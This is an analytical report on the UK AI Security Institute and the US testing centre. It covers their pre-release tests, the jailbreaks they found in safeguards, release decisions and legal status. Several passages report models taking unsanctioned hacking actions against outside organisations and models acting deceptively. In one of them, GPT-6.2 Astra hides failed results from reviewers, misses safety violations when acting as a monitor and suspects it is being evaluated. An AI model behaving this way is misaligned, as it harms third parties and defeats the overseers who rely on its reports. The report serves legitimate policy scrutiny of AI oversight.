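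AISI still got past the safeguards every time. This is probably the best public evidence that a government tester found weaknesses the developer's other testing had missed. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI gives no dates for AISI's rounds of testing. Some may have taken place before the other repairs, and some of AISI's jailbreaks may have overlapped with ones that OpenAI or the private companies found.

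OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking-related jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had designed the attempts to get past earlier models, so the comparison overstates Astra's improvement, but half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

OpenAI credits its own training methods for this improvement. It also tested Astra against known jailbreaks from earlier testing, and the hacking ones no longer produced working exploits on its benchmark. If those jailbreaks included AISI's, OpenAI was retesting AISI's findings, though it ran and graded the test itself. The card's chapter on safeguards describes outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, and four private organisations, but no new round with AISI. The private organisations found no jailbreak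 that met OpenAI's severity criteria. AISI's record with GPT-5.6 is a reason to want its testers to look for jailbreaks too.

### What a count of vulnerabilities leaves out

Official totals are weaker evidence than these cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report for 2025-26, credit AISI with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" through tests before release. Beaumont used the same phrase in December 2025 for just the tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says government testers found flaws both before and after it deployed its models, so the total isn't a reliable count of dangers removed before launch.

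Narayan, the minister for AI, made a stronger claim in March 2026. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament, he told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers had addressed before release. He gave no figure and described no case.

Even an exact count would be a poor measure of severity. In the same review, Beaumont reports that a joint exercise with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That exercise was not proportionally more important than the work that found dozens, because the larger figure probably counts individual successful attacks, while one report to OpenAI could describe a jailbreak that works across a whole subject.

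A flaw is also more urgent if anyone with a customer account can exploit it in an afternoon than if testers needed special access to find it. AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and didn't have to worry about bans, and OpenAI notes that some of the flaws would have been much harder for attackers to discover without such help.

"Addressed" is also used loosely, to cover Anthropic's restructured safeguards, OpenAI's one-day fix and the GPT-5.5 updates that AISI could not verify. A patch can block one wording of an attack but leave a close variant working, so a retest is better evidence that the problem is fixed than a developer's statement that it has made a change.

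The hardest question to answer is whether the developer would have found the flaw anyway. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns, and some of AISI's findings may have duplicated that work. In Anthropic's experience, bug bounties, which pay members of the public to report flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses. This suggests that institutes add most by finding complex weaknesses. If so, a few difficult findings account for most of an institute's value, and a total count does not distinguish them from the easy ones.

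OpenAI may well have missed the ChatGPT Agent flaws for some time without the tests, because the attack required knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI, and even the people who discovered the flaws nearly dismissed them. AISI and the US centre could help the public judge their value by publishing the severity of each finding, the date it was fixed and the result of any retest. They could do this without describing the attacks.

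### Whose tests changed a release?

Ministers have also suggested that AISI influences releases. The UK government's factsheet on the Trends Report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), says AISI's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example.

There is no public evidence that AISI's tests influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026. The New York Times attributes the decision to the company's own fears about the model's hacking ability. AISI published its findings only after the announcement, though it may have given Anthropic earlier results in private. The tests were still useful because they gave outsiders a reason to take the company's fears seriously.

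OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra that August, also because of its own tests. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that it had already stopped some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

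The timing might suggest that AISI had some influence. On 4 August, three days before OpenAI's announcement, AISI published its report on the unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed the incident among recent results that were forcing companies to rethink their assumptions about safety.

But Anthropic's model took nearly all of those actions. OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If AISI's report had been the main cause, Anthropic would have been more likely than OpenAI to slow down.

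AISI's finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations did not stop the launch either. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to get access within days. It limited the strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

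OpenAI's leadership decided to launch on the recommendation of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also introduced a system that monitors customers' agents for actions outside their instructions. AISI's results may have strengthened the case for this system, but OpenAI says it came from the company's experience using Astra internally.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This was a more drastic step than the August delay, but the decisive tests were again internal.

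| Model and decision | Tests or concerns behind the decision | AISI's published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, withheld from the public in April 2026 | Anthropic's fears about its hacking ability | Completed a simulated network attack; published six days later |
| GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 | OpenAI's own assessment | Universal jailbreak in six hours; final repair unverified |
| GPT-5.6, released widely in July 2026 | OpenAI's own assessment, after a limited launch at the White House's request | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
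| GPT-6 Astra, slowed in August 2026 | OpenAI's internal evaluations | None for this model at the time |
| GPT-6 Astra, released in stages in September 2026 | OpenAI's own assessment | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026 | OpenAI's alignment tests | None known |

The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that institutes have never affected a release. AISI keeps much of its work private, and a developer that delayed a launch by a week after a private warning would have little reason to announce it.

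One plausible reason companies respond more readily to findings about safeguards is that a broken safeguard can usually be repaired, sometimes within a day. A dangerous ability has no equivalent quick fix, so the company's main options are to delay the model or limit who can use it, and it loses customers either way. OpenAI also chose not to tie AISI's work on biological safeguards to any one launch. This gave the testers time for repeated rounds, but it also meant that OpenAI could release a model before they were satisfied.

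### Do the tests give developers cover?

Critics can argue that developers gain credibility from a government test while still making every important decision themselves. Schwartz raised a version of this worry in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, when OpenAI offered the US institute early access to its models. He thought a government "stamp of approval" would help the company win trust, and that OpenAI would want one before its competitors. He also warned that lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

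Companies cite the tests when they describe their safety work to the public. Anthropic's page *Voluntary commitments* lists evaluations by both institutes among the ways the company keeps its safety promises. OpenAI's 2025 post claims that outside analysis builds "accountability and trust" in its systems, and lists wider adoption of AI among the benefits. A customer who reads that government experts examined a model could easily assume that the model passed.

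AISI says on its website that its tests are not "government safety certificates", but many customers will see only the company's account of the tests.

OpenAI has also argued for a stronger US centre. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems within a single national regime. OpenAI's stated reason is that national security testing needs expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. That is a good reason, but it doesn't rule out the more cynical explanation that OpenAI wants a friendly examiner that can't fail it.

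How much a test protects a developer from criticism depends largely on whether the bad results are published. OpenAI's safety document for o1 left out the institutes' results, so readers learned only that experts had tested the model. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI admits that government testers broke the model's safeguards in every round and expected to do so again. That makes the card much harder to dismiss as public relations, though the admission, made in July, did not oblige OpenAI to change its launch.

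The argument for the voluntary approach is that companies shared their models and information because the testers were useful and did not treat them as suspects. Anthropic gave the institutes models with no safeguards, details of how its protections worked, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers. The teams were in daily contact at critical stages. Anthropic found that repeated testing with this much access exposed more complex flaws than a single evaluation would. AISI likewise attributes its results to having access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

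A developer would be more guarded with an inspector who might use the same material to fine it. The Constitutional Classifiers work best shows what openness can achieve, because Anthropic and the testers went beyond one jailbreak to the design that had allowed it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave private red teams similar access to the workings of its safeguards, which suggests that a tester's usefulness matters more than whether it is a public body.

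This account convincingly explains how the repairs came about, but it is a much weaker reason to give the developer the only say when a tester expects more failures. Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but a company that can ignore a bad result still has most of the control. OpenAI may have been right to release GPT-5.6 widely. It argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access would help defenders. AISI could report the jailbreaks it found and its doubts, but it had no authority to make OpenAI wait for another round of testing.

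To reduce this problem without giving testers a veto, governments could require developers to state at launch which of an institute's findings remain unresolved. Companies might respond by sharing less, though OpenAI voluntarily came close to making such a statement for GPT-5.6 and still let AISI test Astra before release less than two months later.

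## Did governments act on what the institutes found?

British ministers have acted quickly after hearing from AISI, but mostly to warn people or to support plans they already had. The clearest case of a finding prompting action is an open letter to businesses in April 2026. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham used a letter from AISI to promote an international agreement he had announced in September. The US government took a much closer interest in new models during 2026, but there is little public evidence that the US centre's findings were the reason.

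### The April letter to businesses

On 15 April 2026, two days after AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to Britain's business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had assessed before.

They also wrote that, in AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. This loosely restates AISI's 4.7-month estimate, which covered only the length of cyber tasks. Doubling every 4 months would mean eightfold growth in a year, well above AISI's rate.

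The ministers asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a government-backed certificate called Cyber Essentials, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They acknowledged that these were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats", so AISI's finding made the government's advice more urgent but did not change it. That is defensible because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, such as old software and missing backups, which become more dangerous when attackers are faster.

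AISI's test was only part of the reason for the letter. AISI had reached its faster estimate by February, but ministers wrote only after Anthropic had announced an alarming model. They also mentioned that OpenAI had expanded its own cyber access programme the night before. NCSC head Richard Horne published a similar warning in the Financial Times around the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

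The government would probably have warned businesses even without AISI, but it would have had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of its own product, which sceptical executives could have dismissed as marketing.

### The October security plans

In April, in a letter that took two days to produce, Kendall and Jarvis promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". In October Narayan, the AI minister, said it would appear "soon", and at the end of November the government set a publication date of 9 December.

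Narayan announced several other measures in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that ministers would lead an urgent effort to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. AISI and the NCSC would help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would also amend its cyber security bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

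AISI's tests had shown that models were becoming good at hacking, which is a reason to use them for defence. But government staff had already used frontier models in a series of internal hackathons to find more than 400 software flaws, which they then fixed. This was probably a better argument for the plan to search government systems for more flaws than any score on a simulated network.

The measures on agents and incident reporting were prompted more by the summer's incidents, in which developers' agents hacked several outside organisations during testing, including Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. In a letter about the Hugging Face incident, dated 4 September and published by the UK Parliament, a committee chair asked ministers whether reporting requirements were adequate and voluntary commitments still sufficient. Narayan (2026) told another committee later that month that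 the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

AISI's own July incident, in which agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations, belongs on the same list. It gave ministers evidence about uncontrolled agents, although AISI had not meant to produce that evidence this way.

Narayan also said in the speech that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is the first model named as tested since the White House dropped its request to hold models back from British testers. Muncaster does not report whether AISI had the model before its release.

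### The letter of 29 November

The four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to Burnham is much broader than the April findings. It discusses whether AI could soon build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement), and whether anyone could control the result.

The two directors made these main judgements, according to the passages quoted by Self (2026), in *Burnham*, and Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*:

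- AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
- Nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developer intends.
- There is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.
- On the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

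They introduced the last judgement with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They were also highly uncertain about how far the automation of AI research would go, including whether it would reach full recursive self-improvement.

The evidence came partly from companies and partly from AISI. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. These figures show that AI does a lot of the work, but not how much it speeds the work up. AI could lead nearly all of a company's research and still speed it up only modestly if the company were short of computing power.

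AISI's own tests bear more directly on oversight. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it was also shown a chain of thought. It suspected that it was being examined in 85% of runs. The missed violations are a serious problem for developers who want to use models to check other models. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the letter also repeated AISI's finding that cyber abilities were improving faster than before.

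De Zoete and Burnikell's most important argument for acting early was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is a fair point about a fast process, and it means ministers could not wait for a test result to settle the question. They had to decide how far to trust AISI's judgement.

### How Burnham used it

Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee about the letter the next day and read out two passages, including the one about being highly uncertain. His office published the whole letter that afternoon.

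Burnham's own language was stronger than the passage he read out. He said that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months" and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributes the first phrase to AISI. But the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that Burnham said it after he had finished reading the passage. He may have been repeating what AISI had told him privately.

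Burnham then set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI safety that he hopes the G20 countries will make under Britain's presidency in 2027:

1. People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
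4. Developers build AI for good purposes and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

This plan cannot have originated with the letter, because it was reported more than two months earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reported it on 22 September in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, and Koopman (2026) did so the following day in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. Burnham was under political pressure that month. AJ Bell reported that he faced questions in Parliament after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. News had also just come out that Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model.

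The principles were not entirely new either. Twelve days before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed independent verification and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that the principles echoed its report.

AISI probably influenced the urgency of the announcement. Burnham described it as the start of "a new conversation" and said he had taken considerable advice before making it. He credited AISI, but also other leaders and the developers, some of whom had told him that intervention was needed. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before AISI's letter arrived. Officials could hardly have prepared four principles and a new Cabinet committee between Sunday and Monday afternoon, so the letter looks more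 like a public record of advice Burnham had already heard than what changed his mind.

That still has some value, because the letter let MPs and the public see the reasoning and the doubts behind his claim.

### The cyberattack and the open decisions

The government's most immediate orders that day had a different cause, an attack on Friday 27 November that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told the Liaison Committee the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation into the attack, a review of its lessons and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. He also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

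Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that two days after the hearing, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against such attacks. Most people could see that this advice is sensible without an AI evaluation.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government had already announced that money in the Budget, so it was not a response to the letter.

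| Matter | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leadership within government | Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI |
| International standards | AISI is to publish proposals before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December |
| Manchester Compact | Britain has set out principles and wants agreement by the November 2027 summit |
| AISI's help for other countries | Offered |
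| Cyber rules for government services | Ministers will table an amendment committing them to a review |
| A dedicated AI law | No timetable |

Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, but he did not say which safeguards should come first or who would impose them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted to agree international principles before passing more laws at home. On 20 November, nine days before AISI's letter, the government had answered a call for comprehensive AI legislation by emphasising the role of existing regulators, and the letter did not visibly change that position.

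International agreement will be difficult. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report of 4 December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. At the hearing, Byrne raised the further problem that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. When he asked whether developers would accept the new principles, Burnham replied that some were worried themselves and wanted guardrails, which is encouraging but does not commit them to allowing outside checks.

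### Washington's turn towards reviewing models

The Trump administration had favoured rapid innovation with few restrictions. In early May 2026, reports emerged that it was considering executive action on cybersecurity and "pre-clearance" of new models. The US centre announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day, and Axios called the change sharp.

The New York Times reported later that month that the rules under consideration had some similarities to AISI's approach, and described AISI's work as a blueprint for other governments. The similarities are weak evidence that AISI influenced the rules, because almost any government that wanted to vet models would begin by testing them before release. Trump's order of 2 June also did not make clearance mandatory.

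The administration was worried that models such as Mythos could be used for hacking, a danger that Anthropic and AISI had both publicised in April. The US centre may have given officials similar findings in private, but its results apparently had little influence on the best-documented decision, the Commerce Department's restriction of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

In July, under a programme called Gold Eagle, the government began approving partners to receive the companies' restricted models. This may not have relied on the centre either, because officials could decide who got a model without any test results on its safety. The White House called participation voluntary, but The Next Web reported that CNBC's sources disagreed.

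The September accord relied even less on government testing. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

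Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI when communities across the country were opposing new data centres.

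The companies had added to those fears. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed more incidents of models acting deceptively and wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Public anxiety and the companies' admissions are enough to explain the accord without any finding from the US centre, which had stopped publishing by then.

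The disclosures continued after the signing. In October Anthropic reported that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. Although government systems were the target, the public account came from the developer, not the government's own testers. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) cites the episode as a reason for legislation as well as monitoring by companies.

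## How well has this capacity survived political change, and what protects it?

AISI has kept its budget and headcount through two changes of prime minister, one of which also changed the governing party. The US centre has survived one change of president with its developer agreements largely intact, but without stable leadership or permission to publish. No law guarantees that either body will continue to exist. Both also depend on access to models, which a company or a government can cut off within days.

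### Which parts would last

The parts of this capacity would disappear at very different speeds. These are rough estimates from events since 2023:

| Part | What could destroy it | How fast | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Neglect | Years | Public code, including Inspect |
| Test tasks | Better models | About a year | Published methods and old scores |
| Trained people | A hiring freeze, or better offers elsewhere | Months | Their skills, spread across other organisations |
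| Budget | A new spending decision | One to four years | Work already paid for |
| Access to unreleased models | A developer's decision or a request from Washington | Days | Public and open-weight models |
| Publication | An instruction from senior officials | A day | Earlier reports |
| Legal mandate | Neither body has one | n/a | n/a |

Software is the most durable part of this capacity. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. Because the code is open, they could keep running and repairing it if AISI closed.

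The tests go out of date much faster. The best models became too capable for AISI's expert-level hacking challenges in about a year, so a test suite that nobody updated would soon fail to tell them apart. AISI also keeps its most dangerous tests secret, so outsiders could not continue that work from the published material.

AISI has coped well with losing senior people. Its director, chief technology officer and chief scientist all changed jobs in 2026, but it kept testing. In October the AI minister said it had over a hundred technical experts, about the same number as in March (Narayan 2026, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The US centre has far fewer staff, so losing senior people would hurt it more. A plan reported in October would move three of its senior officials to the White House.

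Access to models is the most fragile part of this capacity. At a hearing in July 2026, Narayan called Britain's ability to evaluate closed models "very tenuous" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Two months later, a White House request put that ability in doubt for more than two weeks. Without early access, AISI would usually discover a model's dangerous abilities only after customers could use them.

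Publication can end just as abruptly. In the United States, senior officials reportedly paused the centre's reports simply by telling it to. Its earlier reports are still on NIST's website, but they don't cover newer models. British ministers could presumably give AISI the same instruction.

AISI's funding is more secure than its access because the 2025 spending review set budgets up to 2029-30, though a later chancellor could reopen them. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress gave the US centre "up to" $10 million for 2026, wording that sets no minimum.

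### Why AISI has fared better

Two cases can't settle why AISI has been more stable, but they make legal form an unlikely explanation. The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT, and the US centre is part of NIST, so neither is a separate legal body. AISI has already come through a reorganisation of the departments around it. By September, Narayan was a minister in both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A directorate is easy to move but also easy to close, because ministers would not need to pass a law.

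Size probably explains part of the difference. A team of a hundred can lose its chief scientist and carry on, while a very small one may lose a whole area of expertise when two people leave. But AISI lost its access for a time despite its size, while the smaller American centre kept its own. AISI is also large partly because successive governments chose to fund it, so its size reflects political support as much as it protects against losing it.

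Both governments also shifted their language from safety to security. This may have helped AISI's budget, since the Treasury made its multi-year settlement four months after the renaming, but AISI had also received generous funding under its old name. In Washington, the concern with security gave officials a reason to put important tests into a classified process run by other agencies, and may have contributed to the pause in publication. A security mission can therefore protect a testing body's funding while making its work less public.

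Support from senior politicians best fits the British record as an explanation of what protects AISI. Sunak created AISI, and Burnham's office published its letter in November. Narayan attends cabinet and reportedly lobbied Washington to restore AISI's access. The Cabinet Office, Burnham and Narayan jointly announced Leung's appointment as vice-chair, and she also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

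The US centre has also had plenty of attention from the White House, but as a result it lost a director and, according to press reports, stopped publishing its reports. Closeness to power helps a testing body only if the people in power want its independent findings, and one reshuffle can end it. AISI is somewhat more secure because a Conservative government founded it and a Labour government has kept it, so neither main party can easily call it the other's project.

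### Britain's promised law

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. By October 2026 it had not introduced a bill, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

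According to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, the planned bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body with some independence from ministers. The campaign group ControlAI went further and proposed making AISI an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. It also argued that the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

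If Parliament set up AISI by law, ministers would have to go back to Parliament to abolish it. They would also find it harder to block its reports if the law required it to publish. But an arm's-length AISI might be less close to the prime minister, and that closeness seems to have been its best protection so far.

#### The case for staying voluntary

Narayan made the fullest case for the present arrangement at the July hearing. He told the committee that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had early access to models because of a statute. Britain was also the only country outside the United States that could test closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He attributed this access to AISI's skill, and argued that ministers should judge any change by whether it preserved that access. He did not rule out a statutory footing later.

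Legally requiring companies to cooperate could slow AISI down and reduce the openness that made its joint work on safeguards productive. A law that can make a company hand over a model can't easily make its engineers explain quickly how the safeguards work. A company that expects a penalty may also have its lawyers check every answer first.

This is a good argument against replacing cooperation with compulsion, but a weaker one against a legal minimum. AISI could have a legal right to test each major model for a fixed period and still negotiate for anything more. The inspection clause that ministers proposed adding to the cyber security bill in October could become such a minimum.

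Events since July have also weakened Narayan's case. The EU gained a legal power to demand access less than a month after the hearing, but it has not announced an evaluation, so there is still no public example of compulsion working better or worse than consent. Narayan argued that the result is what matters, and by that standard the voluntary system failed, at least briefly, with the September restriction.

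A British statute might not have prevented that failure, because the request came from the companies' own government. Britain could have threatened to keep a company's models off the British market, but that would have hurt British customers too. Narayan also pointed out that Britain has no legal control over the capable open models from China.

#### The case for legal powers

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that Britain was "entirely dependent" on American goodwill. He pointed out that AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 and that its results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

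A legal right to test would address Maynard's complaint about time, but some critics also want a power to stop a release. In June a member of the House of Lords told a minister that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released a model anyway. Some of the flaws could reportedly have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances. In the question, published on Parallel Parliament, the peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

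Ritchie makes the same point more generally in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, arguing that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but has no power to respond if the developer refuses. This objection would hold even if AISI had perfect access. Giving that power to a separate regulator might let AISI remain a technical adviser, though developers would still know that its findings could lead to a ban.

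In his October speech Narayan compared the situation to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. He was right that a law without expert staff is weak. But his critics can use the comparison too, since the factory inspectors had a law to enforce and a right to enter the mills.

### The American bills

The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill to write the US centre into law. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That would double its maximum funding for 2026 but be less than a quarter of AISI's annual funding. Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money.

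Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the argument to endanger the bill.

The vote came in the same month as the reported order to stop publishing, so support from both parties in Congress did not protect the centre from White House officials. A bill that guaranteed only the centre's existence and budget would not protect it from them either. To protect publication, Congress would have to require reports and limit the reasons for withholding them.

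By early December there were also three stronger proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
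| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE draft would help government testing the most, because evaluators could examine a model before the developer used it, even internally. It would also let the centre require limits on how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three drafts, but point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Models have become too capable for AISI's tests in less time than that.

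The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary block a release, but the Commerce Department already houses a centre whose directors and reports have been vulnerable to political decisions. A stronger tester in the same department could be harder for developers to ignore, but the White House might still be able to silence it just as easily.

The prospects are uncertain. The SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety were Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called this notable given the White House's steadfast opposition to regulating AI.

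### Answering to Parliament

MPs on the Business and Trade Committee asked AISI for a meeting in July 2026, for their inquiry into AI and work, and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members were unavailable. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a reply by 15 September.

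AISI was dealing with the aftermath of its own testing incident for much of that time, which may explain the delay but also gave MPs good reason to want a meeting. On the day of Byrne's letter, the minister told Parliament about the summer's incidents and named AISI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial intelligence update*).

Other MPs were asking about AISI's partners. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which helps fund AISI's Alignment Project. Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

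De Zoete appeared before Byrne's committee on 13 October, with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on the panel before his. Irving appeared before them, as chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. That afternoon, MPs could therefore question the institute, its former chief scientist and the companies it tests.

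According to Byrne, officials admitted at the hearing that the government had not decided how or when it would act on AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced an open-ended inquiry that would track commitments and return to unanswered questions. That should make it harder for AISI to put off the next request.

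Besides access to AISI's director, the government faced pressure over AI regulation. In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support a bill banning artificial superintelligence, but the government opposed it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinated AI regulation.

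By 23 October, The House, a magazine about Parliament, had asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. AISI is well suited to finding out what models can do and telling ministers, but it was never set up to stop a release. Byrne's committee reached a similar view in November, when it called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted its voluntary cooperation and access to talent protected.

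Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access to models. AISI could help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI agents do. This work would be harder for Washington to interrupt, and more of it would outlast AISI. But private firms and universities could also do much of it, and few of them could replace a government team that sees dangerous models before release.

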